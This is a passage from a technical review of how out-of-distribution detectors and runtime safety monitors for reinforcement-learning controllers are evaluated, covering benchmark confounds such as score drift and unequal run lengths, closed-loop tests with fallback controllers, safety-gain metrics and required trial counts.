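| Stuck engine control | The simulator repeats an old command | Online | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Gradual wear | Movements grow over 200 steps | Online | 0.869 | 0.487 |
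| Late readings | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | Post hoc | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| Altered response to one command | Movements grow only when the policy commands the main engine | Online | 0.636 | 0.876 |

The four faults that are easiest to detect are all injected post hoc, but they also disturb the readings more directly than the others. The benchmark doesn't inject the same fault in both ways, so its results don't prove that post-hoc injection makes a fault easier to detect.

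AUROC is almost the same for larger movements and the stuck engine control, but the false-positive rate is three times as high for the stuck control. Kernel density, the best detector for that fault, took 45 steps on average to raise an alarm, or 13% of the 334 steps after the fault began. If most of those early steps look normal, a threshold that misses at most 5% of faulty steps has to be set well within the range of clean scores.

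The result for scrambled readings is probably too optimistic. The benchmark shuffles each affected reading across all the steps after the onset, so the reading at step 170 may be a value from step 480. A real software error can mix up only current and past readings. Using future readings can make a lander briefly appear to be on the ground while it is still high in the air, which is easy to detect.

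The strength of a fault can matter as much as its type. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM, the prediction-error detector, on larger movements at five strengths. The following results show their severity settings converted into the size of the change.

| Size of each movement, compared with normal | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 0.564 |
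| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The AUROC of 0.927 in the first table applies to a lander whose movements have more than doubled. If the policy starts to crash at 1.3 times the normal movement, the relevant AUROC is 0.714.

### Scores that rise without a fault

Many earlier tests compared the steps after the shift began with the steps before it in the same run. Scores often rise during a run even when there is no shift, so a detector can do well in such a test simply because its scores increase over time.

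The remedy is a matched-time comparison, which takes the clean scores from the twin run at the same time steps. If $z$ is a score, the two versions of AUROC are

$$A_{\text{raw}}=P\bigl(z^{\text{faulty}}_{\text{after}}>z^{\text{faulty}}_{\text{before}}\bigr),\qquad
A_{\text{matched}}=P\bigl(z^{\text{faulty}}_{\text{after}}>z^{\text{clean}}_{\text{after}}\bigr),$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the onset of the fault, and ties count as half. Suppose a detector's clean scores rise by 1 at every step, and a fault begins at step 4.

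| Run | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 4 to 6 | Raw AUROC | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | – | – |
| Fault with no effect on the score | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fault that adds 0.5 to the score | 1, 2, 3 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The raw comparison gives a perfect result for a fault that the detector can't detect. The matched-time result for the last row may look low, given that every faulty score is higher than the clean score at the same step. But the calculation pools the steps after the onset, so it also compares the faulty score at step 4 with the clean score at step 6. Matched-time AUROC can therefore understate a detector that would work well with a separate baseline for each time step.

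The most misleading raw result in OOD-RL-Bench came from a detector that measures how quickly nearby trajectories move apart. Its average raw AUROC was 0.901, slightly below PEDM's 0.935. In the matched-time comparison, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance, while PEDM's fell to 0.874.

Mittag and colleagues also tested the detectors on clean flights alone, labelling every step from 166 onwards as faulty although no fault had occurred. A detector whose scores don't drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but the divergence detector reached 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, were between 0.64 and 0.68. The AUROC for kernel density was 0.376 because its scores tend to fall during a flight, so a raw comparison would make it look worse than it is.

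The benchmark also reports a simpler correction, which subtracts the clean-run result from the raw one and adds 0.5:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}}=A_{\text{raw}}-A_{\text{clean run}}+0.5,$$

with the answer limited to the range from 0 to 1. Applied to PEDM's averages, it gives less than 0.80, well below the matched-time result of 0.874. Subtraction can overcorrect because AUROC has a maximum of 1. If drift already puts most later scores above the earlier ones, a real fault can add little to the raw figure. The adjusted figure is useful as a warning sign, but the matched-time result is the better estimate.

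In their November study, Mittag and colleagues repeated the clean-run check in six environments. Eight of the fifteen detectors reported faults that did not exist. ACTI was one of the eight, although it subtracts a baseline for each time step. The baseline comes from only 20 episodes, which may be too few to remove the drift completely.

The error also exaggerated the value of giving the detector the agent's action. In an early trial with one policy and raw comparisons, adding the action appeared to raise AUROC by about 0.09. With matched-time comparisons and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. The researchers changed both conditions at once, so it is unclear how much of the apparent gain came from drift and how much from the choice of policy.

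A comparison that removes drift could also remove real evidence of a fault. To test for this, Mittag and colleagues divided the matched runs into blocks of 25 steps and randomly swapped the "clean" and "faulty" labels within blocks 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones, so each had detected real evidence of a fault.

### What matching cannot correct

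In service, a detector has no matching clean episode to compare with the current one. If its scores rise before every landing, it can have an excellent matched-time AUROC and still raise a false alarm whenever the lander approaches the ground. The clean alarm rate at a fixed threshold would reveal this problem, so a published result needs to report both figures.

Matching is also less exact for online faults. The twin runs still describe the same flight after a post-hoc fault, but after an online fault the policy reacts to the changed conditions and the flights diverge. By step 300, the clean lander may be on the ground while the faulty one is still hovering. A detector that gives low scores to landed craft would then appear to detect the fault, even if hovering is normal. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these later consequences in the result, so a high AUROC for an online fault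 may reflect a late effect of the fault rather than the fault itself.

### Correlated noise in 2024

Benchmarks from 2021 mostly used faults that stayed constant or varied independently at each step. According to Aljaafari and colleagues, Danesh and Fern's eight faults were random noise, sensor shutdown, faulty calibration, sensor drift, wind from either side, altered gravity and changes to the agent's body. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found that ensembles were the best of three uncertainty methods on altered physics and corrupted images.

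In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues tested detectors on noise that starts to persist between steps at a random point in each episode. They used three noise strengths, chosen to reduce the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

The simplest test used a constant state and a single noisy reading. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when each noise value depended on the previous one, and 0.50 when it depended on the value two steps earlier. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83.

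The study compared steps before and after the onset in the same episode, so drift could have distorted some of its results. Drift is unlikely to explain the result of the simplest test, because clean scores should not rise when the state is constant. It also can't easily explain a contrast in the tests with a reaching arm and noisy observations. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.84 for noise that depended on the previous step, but only 0.50 for noise that depended on the value two steps earlier. Any drift in normal arm movements would have affected both tests.

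PEDM's weakness with persistent noise is therefore probably real, but the size of DEXTER's lead is less certain in the tests with moving systems.

### Runs that end at different times

A similar error occurs when successful runs end early and failed runs continue to a time limit, because longer runs have more chances to produce a high score. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this error for monitors that predict when a robot will fail at its task.

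The comparison included a clock that counts steps and receives no sensor data. The clock raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than most successful ones. On the PushT task, every failed run continued to the limit of 38 steps. The clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for the published detector FIPER. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one.

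Li and colleagues also derived the highest balanced accuracy that a clock can reach. If $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $\tau$, the limit is

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\max_\tau\,[F_S(\tau)-F_F(\tau)]\right).$$

If 90% of successful runs but no failed ones have ended by step 30, a detector that uses only elapsed time (a "clock") can reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95 by flagging every run still going after that step. The highest balanced accuracy a clock could reach was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 sets of stored runs examined. In a separate experiment with 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

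Detectors can legitimately use elapsed time, since a live monitor can also measure how long a task has taken. But an alarm that comes after most successful runs have finished is a poor early warning. Scoring late alarms lower reduced the clock's advantage, and under that scoring the clock never significantly beat FIPER.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an even larger effect for robots that follow written instructions. Successful runs lasted a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and run length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Four detectors scored between 0.836 and 1.000 on whole runs. On the first five steps, which every run reached, they scored between 0.444 and 0.629, and none was clearly better than chance. Five steps may be too few for a problem to develop, so the detectors could still give useful warnings later in a run.

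A fair test of later warnings compares only runs that are still active at the same step. When Li and colleagues made this comparison on PushT, FIPER was no better than chance at any of the points they could test. OOD tests need the same precaution if clean flights end at touchdown and faulty ones continue to the time limit.

### Choosing fault strengths before seeing the results

In the November study, Mittag and colleagues fixed the fault strengths before running any detector, so they could not use the detectors' scores to choose strengths that favoured one method.

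For each combination of fault and environment, the researchers applied the fault at many settings across 20 starting conditions and measured how much it changed the trajectory. They measured sensor faults by the difference between the altered and clean readings, and stuck controls by the difference between the commanded and executed actions. They then selected five fault strengths, with effects of about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could produce.

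Only 39 of the 54 combinations passed this screening. The researchers rejected the others for one of four reasons:

- The effect became smaller as the setting increased.
- Fewer than five distinct strengths were available.
- The simulation became unstable at high strengths.
- The action that triggered the fault was too rare or too common.

Late readings and the altered response to certain actions each failed in four of the six environments, so the November study's main averages leave out both faults. The exclusions were not based on detector results, but these were also the two hardest faults in OOD-RL-Bench, so leaving them out makes detection easier on average.

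The researchers had planned to require six usable faults in every environment, but they lowered this to four after the screening and before testing any detector. They report when and why they made the change, so a reader can accept it.

The five strengths are relative to each fault's maximum, so 20% of the largest sensor shift may be more dangerous than 80% of the largest noise. The researchers also chose the strengths using one trial policy, and the same strengths may have affected the policies in the main test differently.

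### Testing several policies

More flights by the same policy make a result more precise, but only for that policy. Another training run may produce a lander that descends faster or tilts more, which changes both the clean data and the response to a fault. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues therefore trained ten policies in each environment and kept all of them, regardless of performance. Each policy had its own clean data, fitted detectors and thresholds. They treated each policy, not each episode, as one independent observation.

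The next table compares the same detectors' LunarLander results in the two studies. The July figures are for one policy and one fault strength, and the November figures are averages over ten policies and five fault strengths.

| Fault | Detector | July AUROC | November AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled readings | Simple window statistics | 0.999 | 0.940 |
| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.790 |
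| Gradual wear | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.733 |

Three of the four results are lower in November. Weaker faults probably explain much of the drop, and the November policies also took random actions on 5% of steps. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy, but it shows that a figure such as 0.927 is specific to one test, not a general property of the detector.

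The researchers also chose their three main comparisons before seeing any results: ACTI against PEDM, against a version without actions, and against a version without the reverse model. Fifteen detectors make 105 possible pairs, and some would probably differ by chance. Choosing in advance prevents a team from reporting only the most flattering comparisons.

### What stored trajectories leave out

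When testers add sensor faults to a run after recording it, the policy never receives the altered readings. Suppose they change a lander's height reading to zero while it is still far above the ground. In the recorded run, the policy still acts on the correct height and lands safely. In a real flight with the same fault, it might switch off the engines because the craft appears to have landed.

Adding a fault to a recorded run can make the fault look either harder or easier to detect. The craft in the recording never falls, so the detector can't use the fall as evidence. But the recording also shows a height of zero while the engine is still firing normally, which is an unnatural combination. A detector that receives both the height and the engine action could respond to this mismatch, even though it might not occur if the policy had reacted to the false height.

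Tests with late readings have the same limitation. A policy that acts on old readings tends to brake too late and then overcorrect. The resulting swings might be much easier to detect than the delay itself, but they don't appear in a post-hoc test. The benchmark's AUROC of 0.697 could therefore underestimate how well the delay would be detected in a real flight. We also can't tell from it whether the swings would become visible before a crash.

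Online injection includes the policy's reaction, but the detectors still score the flight afterwards. Mittag and colleagues say their results do not represent a complete system for responding to faults in real time. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that monitors for robot policies passed 61 of 75 checks of detection and timing, but that acting on their alarms was never better than not intervening in the 15 cases tested.

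Both studies by Mittag and colleagues also use simple fault histories, in which each fault begins one-third of the way through the run and no two faults occur together. An engineer worried about a sensor failure just before touchdown would have to repeat the test with faults that begin later. Because the faults and code are public, later developers may tune their detectors to these faults. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on types of fault that the developers have not used.

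### Checklist for a published result

- Look for the physical size of the fault, not just its name or severity level. In July, the fault that depended on one command made movements larger. In November, a fault with the same name made them smaller.
- Find out whether the policy received the altered readings. If it did not, the result leaves out its reaction to them.
- Check that fitting, calibration and test runs were separate, and that no detector used information from later steps.
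- Look for matched-time results and a check on clean runs. A raw AUROC of 0.90 means little if the same detector scores 0.81 when there is no fault.
- Compare the lengths of clean and faulty runs. If they differ, the paper should report how well a simple clock performs.
- Count the trained policies, not just the episodes, and look for a confidence interval across policies.
- Check when the researchers chose the fault strengths and main comparisons, and which faults they excluded.
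- Read the AUROC together with the threshold rule, the clean alarm rate and the detection delay. The paper should also explain how it counts runs without an alarm.
- Look for the share of faults detected before the last safe switching time. An average delay is not a substitute.
- Check whether any alarm started a fallback. If none did, the paper has tested a detector but not a complete runtime monitor.

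## Testing the monitor, policy and fallback together

In their 2024 robot-arm experiment, Haider and colleagues tested first whether three detectors detected changes in the environment, and then whether the alarms came early enough to prevent an accident. The detectors did much worse on the second test.

### A robot arm that drops boxes

A simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper had to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target. At each step, the policy received 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target. After training, it succeeded in 99 of 100 clean episodes and caused no accidents. An accident meant the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

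The researchers then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five changes. The box was twice as large in every dimension, 20 times as heavy, replaced by a sphere, placed near the edge of the table, or sliding at 0.25 m/s.

Three detectors were fitted to 100 clean episodes. One measured the distance to the nearest clean state, one used a recurrent network to predict the next few states, and the third, PEDM, used prediction error. When every step in a changed environment counted as OOD, their average AUROCs were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

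The second test needed a threshold and a deadline. The team set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from separate clean episodes. They found the deadline, which is the last safe switching time, by replaying each episode that had ended in an accident:

1. Restore the exact starting conditions and run the policy again.
2. One step before the accident, switch to a fallback that does nothing, so that the arm stops moving.
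3. If the accident still happens, start again and switch one step earlier.
4. End the search at the first switch that prevents the accident.

If the accident happens at step $t_c$ and the search ends at step $t_I$, the fallback needs $t_c-t_I$ steps of notice. An alarm at step $t_d$ is in time only if $t_d\le t_I$. The last three columns of the table convert the published detection rates into numbers of episodes.

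| Change | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable by stopping | Average notice needed | In time: nearest state | In time: recurrent network | In time: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps | 43 | 49 | 51 |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Sliding box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps | 12 | 22 | 20 |

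The published detection rates average 52% for the nearest-state detector, 55% for the recurrent network and 65% for PEDM. These rates correspond to whole numbers of episodes only if the denominator includes every accident, even those that stopping could not prevent. Counting only preventable accidents raises the averages to 61%, 68% and 78%.

The heavy box caused the most late alarms. Its weight does not appear in the 25 numbers, so a detector cannot react to it until the arm tries to move the box. By then, few steps may remain before the box falls.

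### Preventable accidents and false alarms

Stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents with the sliding box, probably because the box keeps sliding after the arm stops. A better detector could not raise that number, but a fallback that caught the box might.

The method also has a gap, because the search ended at the latest successful switch without checking whether earlier switches would work too. If the arm stopped before gripping the sliding box, the box might slide off the table, but the test would still count that early alarm as in time.

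The average false-positive rates, between 81% and 85%, match how often the detector raised an alarm during accident-free episodes in the changed environments, not in unchanged ones. With the box near the edge, for example, PEDM raised an alarm in about 46 of the 88 episodes without an accident. Those alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar conditions but were not needed to prevent harm.

Some of these false positives would also have done very little harm, because stopping the arm would only have interrupted episodes in which the policy failed anyway. With the large box, 48 of the 100 episodes had no accident, but the policy completed the task in only 14 of the 100. At least 34 of the accident-free episodes were therefore failures.

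An easier way to check timing is to score the detector on only the early part of each episode. *The Gate, Not the Cache* (2026) did this for robot policies that skip some of their calculations to save time. In the first third of an episode, when intervention was still possible, two detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.65. One of them reached 0.80 over whole episodes, but only because failed episodes lasted longer.

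In the robot-arm experiment, no alarm stopped the arm. The researchers calculated afterwards which alarms would have been early enough. Finding out what a hand-over does requires the alarm to trigger one during the run.

### Video streaming with a live hand-over

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested a monitor, policy and fallback together in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy, Pensieve, chooses the quality of an online video every few seconds. High quality looks better, but the video stalls if the network is too slow to deliver it. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video has already downloaded.

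The measure of success rewards high quality and penalises stalls and sudden changes:

$$\text{QoE}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(R_n-\mu T_n\bigr)-\sum_{n=2}^{N}\lvert R_n-R_{n-1}\rvert.$$

QoE stands for quality of experience, $R_n$ is the bitrate of video segment $n$, $T_n$ is how long the video stalls while that segment downloads, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for stalling.

The researchers used six sets of network speeds, two from real mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial ones. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. They compared three triggers for the hand-over:

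- Novelty detection compared recent network speeds with those in training, and handed over after three unfamiliar results in a row.
- A policy ensemble measured disagreement between five separately trained policies.
- A value ensemble measured disagreement between five estimates of one policy's future reward.

They set the thresholds so that all three monitored systems had the same QoE when training and test conditions matched. In those conditions, the monitored systems did better than Buffer-Based but worse than Pensieve alone, because they sometimes switched to the fallback unnecessarily.

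In mismatched conditions, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than random choices. All three triggers improved its average, median and worst results. Novelty detection had the best average and worst-case results, while the value ensemble had the best single result. With the policy ensemble, its average was still worse than random choices.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five policies had learned different but equally good strategies. They therefore disagreed even in familiar conditions, and the calibrated threshold had to allow for that disagreement. Each policy in the ensemble also took about eight hours to train, compared with less than eight seconds for the novelty detector.

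Video streaming is an easy case for a runtime monitor. Decisions are seconds apart, and each trigger needed at most about 4 milliseconds. A late alarm is still useful because the fallback can improve the rest of the video, whereas in the robot-arm experiment an alarm was useless once the box had fallen.

A newer study shows the downside of intervening more often. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tested learned streaming policies on Starlink satellite connections, with a fixed rule that corrected unsafe requests. For a policy called SABR, a stricter version of the rule reduced the share of severely disrupted sessions from 12.33% to 11.01%, but it also raised the share of corrected requests from 11.26% to 12.48% and lowered QoE by about 1%. The rule did not use an OOD score, but the trade-off is the same.

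### Power grids and laboratory robots

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, simulated a local electricity network with 907 connection points. A reinforcement learning policy controlled generators, batteries and other equipment. When several neural networks disagreed too much about the policy's future reward, control switched to a fallback optimiser that calculated the cheapest settings within the electricity network's limits.

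The study also compared this score with four standard detectors. All had AUROCs between 0.967 and 0.986, so they seemed almost equally good at recognising unusual conditions. Zhang then checked whether higher scores went with greater harm, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with lost reward was 0.61 for the disagreement score and between −0.16 and −0.22 for the standard detectors. A detector can therefore recognise unusual conditions well without showing which ones are harmful.

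Zhang set the threshold using states where the policy did much worse than a reference policy. With a threshold meant to miss 10% of those states, the fallback took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the policy's excess constraint cost, which measures violations of voltage and load limits. With a threshold meant to miss 20%, the fallback took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost.

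These reductions look less impressive when compared with choosing episodes at random. A perfect fallback that took over in a random 75.8% of episodes would remove about 76% of the excess cost on average. Using the score to choose episodes removed about 18 percentage points more than random choice at the first setting and about 26 more at the second.

In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated laboratory arm that lifts, places and inserts glassware. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. When the policies disagreed for long enough, a rule-based controller took over. Each result comes from three sets of 100 episodes.

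Hand-overs raised the success rate for placing glassware from 63.7% to 98.3% with five policies, and for inserting a vial into a rack from 42.0% to 68.0% with fifteen policies. The test conditions varied only as much as those in training, so these improvements come from correcting the policies' ordinary mistakes and are little evidence of how well hand-overs handle new faults.

Handing over to the fallback sometimes caused harm. With ten policies and the most relaxed threshold, success at lifting rose from 93.0% to 99.3%, but the share of episodes with a dropped or badly tilted object rose from 0% to 0.7%. That is about two episodes in 300, which could be chance, but Jones and colleagues observed the fallback taking over at a bad moment and tipping the object. On the insertion task, hand-overs did not reduce safety violations. Sometimes the vial was already badly placed with no alarm raised,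 and the fallback could not correct it.

A closed-loop result can also be better than the recorded-data test suggests. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested a failure detector for robot policies. On recorded runs of one policy, the detector flagged 80% of failures at its working threshold. In 10,000 live episodes with the same policy, only one failure occurred without an alarm. One likely reason is that the recorded-data test scored only some of the images from each run. The live result does not show how many of the interventions were necessary.

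### Comparing the system with the fallback alone

A closed-loop test should run the policy alone, the fallback alone and the complete system. Without the fallback-only run, a monitor can look successful simply because it switches to a better controller most of the time.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) reports all three for a task in which a motor must swing up a pendulum. Returns closer to zero are better.

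| Controller | Average return | Goal reached | Actions from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy alone | −341 | 77% | 0% |
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | 100% |
| Both together, conservative setting | −215 | 100% | 88.3% |

The policy and fallback, combined through the monitor, did better than either controller alone, although the policy supplied only about one action in eight. With a poorly trained policy, the combined return was −372, almost the same as for the fallback alone, so removing the policy and the monitor would have barely changed the return.

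### Harm prevented, harm remaining and work lost

AUROC and detection delay do not measure what a monitor does for the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that do. Let $S$ be a safety score and $M$ a score for useful work, both averaged over the same test episodes. Then

$$\text{Safety Gain}=S_{\text{monitored}}-S_{\text{unmonitored}},$$
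$$\text{Residual Hazard}=S_{\text{ideal}}-S_{\text{monitored}},$$
$$\text{Availability Cost}=M_{\text{unmonitored}}-M_{\text{monitored}}.$$

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to measure three effects of a monitor by running the same scenarios in a simulator with and without it. Safety Gain is the harm the monitor prevents, Residual Hazard is the harm that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the harm without a monitor.

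Suppose a team runs 1,000 episodes that all contain a fault, once with the policy alone and once with the complete system.

| Policy alone | Complete system | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The fallback prevents it | 70 |
| Accident | The alarm comes too late | 20 |
| Accident | No alarm | 10 |
| Task completed | No hand-over, task completed | 780 |
| Task completed | Needless hand-over, no accident | 115 |
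| Task completed | Needless hand-over, and the fallback causes an accident | 5 |

The policy alone has 100 accidents and the complete system has 35, so the Safety Gain is 0.065 and the Residual Hazard is 0.035. The complete system also finishes 120 fewer tasks, which is an Availability Cost of 0.12. In a test on recorded data, the detector would raise alarms in 90 of the 100 accident episodes, but the complete system prevents only 65 accidents, net of those it causes.

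The result also depends on how common faults are in service. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a fault, and the monitor hands over needlessly in 2% of clean episodes. In 100,000 episodes, there are 100 faults, and the monitor prevents 6.5 accidents on average. It also causes about 2,000 needless hand-overs. If one in 200 of these leads to an accident, the monitor causes 10 accidents and makes the system more dangerous. Testers should therefore weight faulty and clean episodes by how often each occurs in service.

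Guerin and colleagues used 53 simulated drives to show how much the choice of measure matters. In these drives, a car had to brake for a pedestrian while the researchers disturbed its camera images. They first counted errors in individual images, and by that measure the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard at an Availability Cost of only 0.065.

They then counted accidents. About 15% of the drives without the monitor ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these. It also cut the car's moving time by 80%. The simulated car stopped instantly at the first alarm and never started again, so a single false alarm could leave it stationary for most of a drive. A monitor that can return control to the policy would lose less driving time.

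Testers should measure separately whether control returns to the policy. *AutoIntervene* (2026) tested robots that hand over to a human operator, and recorded whether control passed to the operator after a failure, whether it returned to the policy after the operator had solved the problem, and whether successful runs continued without interruption. An older method, LazyDAgger, often left the operator in charge because the policy's actions still differed from the operator's during the recovery.

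### From simulation to limited operation

The fallback needs its own test before it is connected to the monitor. *SafeExplorer* (2026) recommends starting the fallback from states in which the policy is about to fail and counting how often it prevents the failure. For a simulated walking robot, a fallback that prevented 97% of these failures reduced falls during training by a factor of 3.94. Fallbacks that prevented 72% and 58% led to about three times as many falls as using no fallback. The policies were still learning, so these factors may not apply to a frozen policy, but the test requires few resources in either case.

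Tests of the complete system can then proceed in three stages, from the least to the most dangerous.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with live faults | Whether hand-overs prevent accidents caused by the simulated faults | The effects of faults or delays missing from the simulator |
| Real operation with alarms logged but not acted on | How often and when the monitor would hand over | Whether the fallback would work |
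| Limited operation with live hand-overs | How the complete system behaves within set limits | Its response to rare faults or to conditions outside the limits |

In simulation, the detector should run at its real speed, with realistic sensor and hand-over delays. Otherwise the test can count a late score as an early one, as in the Duckiebot collisions. Testers should also introduce faults at many points in an episode, because the same fault may be harmless at the start and leave no time to respond near the end. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that simulated collision rates do not replace validation in the real system.

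In the second stage, the policy or a human stays in control even when the monitor raises an alarm. Only the first alarm in each run corresponds to a hand-over that would have happened, because the fallback would then have changed the rest of the run. The team can estimate the number of needless hand-overs from these first alarms, but serious faults may be too rare to appear.

The third stage limits the possible harm, for example through low speeds, an empty test area and a human with separate controls. But these limits can also make the monitor's job easier. In the braking example, the vehicle had 20 steps before it had to brake at 10 m/s. At 8 m/s, it has

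$$N=\frac{20}{8}\left(20-\frac{8^2}{2\times5}\right)=34$$

steps. A monitor that needs 30 steps would pass every test at 8 m/s and fail at 10 m/s. Each time the team relaxes a limit, it should recalculate the last safe switching time and repeat the tests that depend on it.

### How many trials are enough

A test without a single miss doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence:

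$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if there are no misses in 300 trials, the miss rate is probably below about 1%. A miss is a trial in which a fault required a hand-over and the system didn't make one in time. Episodes without a fault don't count as trials.

A single miss raises the number of trials needed considerably.

| Misses | Upper limit after 300 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 1% |
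|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

A team that corrects the monitor after one miss in 300 trials has a new system, so it needs to run 300 new trials rather than repeat only the failed one.

The limit applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 300 trials cover nine faults equally, each fault has about 33 trials, and its limit is about 9%. A limit of 1% for each fault requires about 2,700 trials in total. Even these would give no information about a tenth fault, which is a serious gap because the monitor is meant to detect unexpected conditions.

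The trials must also be independent. Repeating one fault 300 times from almost the same starting position may provide little more evidence than one trial. Changing the random seed helps only if it changes something that affects detection or recovery. The limit applies only to the policy tested, as does a result from recorded data.

Running 3,000 trials is practical in simulation and would support a miss-rate limit of 0.1%, but only for the simulated system. Even a smaller number of physical trials can reveal a large difference between the simulator and the machine, but 30 successful trials are still consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%.

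### Upkeep after deployment

A policy update can invalidate earlier tests even if the monitor stays the same. The new policy can visit different states and change the scale of any score that depends on its own networks. Zhang calibrated each trained model separately because the models' uncertainty scores were not comparable. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that its monitor depends on the policy, and in one system it retrains both together.

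After a policy update, engineers should collect new clean episodes, refit or recheck the detector and reset the threshold. They also need to repeat the closed-loop fault tests, because stored runs contain the old policy's reactions. The policy, monitor and fallback should share one version number, so that replacing any of them triggers these checks. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends new physical trials that cover earlier failures, previously successful tasks and normal variation in operation.

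Recalibration can also hide a fault. Suppose a gripper wears out over six months and engineers refit the detector every month to the latest data. Each month's wear becomes part of the clean data, so the score may never rise much. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a reference set from when the machine was known to be healthy and comparing new data with it before each recalibration. If the scores have risen because a camera mount is loose, engineers should repair the mount instead of recalibrating.

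Each hand-over needs a record that can be used to find its cause. *Physical AI* lists the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, the intervention and the outcome. For an OOD monitor, the record should also include the scores before the alarm and when each one arrived. Reviewers can then sort alarms into useful hand-overs, harmless changes and monitor faults. They should also search for accidents and near misses that triggered no alarm, since reviewing only alarms can't find missed faults.

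In the earlier example with rare faults, the monitor caused about 300 needless hand-overs for each accident it prevented. If a human had to confirm each hand-over, ignoring the alarm would almost always be harmless, so operators could get used to ignoring alarms. A closed-loop test with attentive volunteers would not reveal this habit.

The team should therefore record how often operators override or delay a hand-over and how long they take to respond. Occasional drills with a simulated fault can show whether operators still respond before the last safe switching time. If response times grow, the measured Safety Gain no longer applies, and the team must reduce needless alarms or let an automatic fallback act first.
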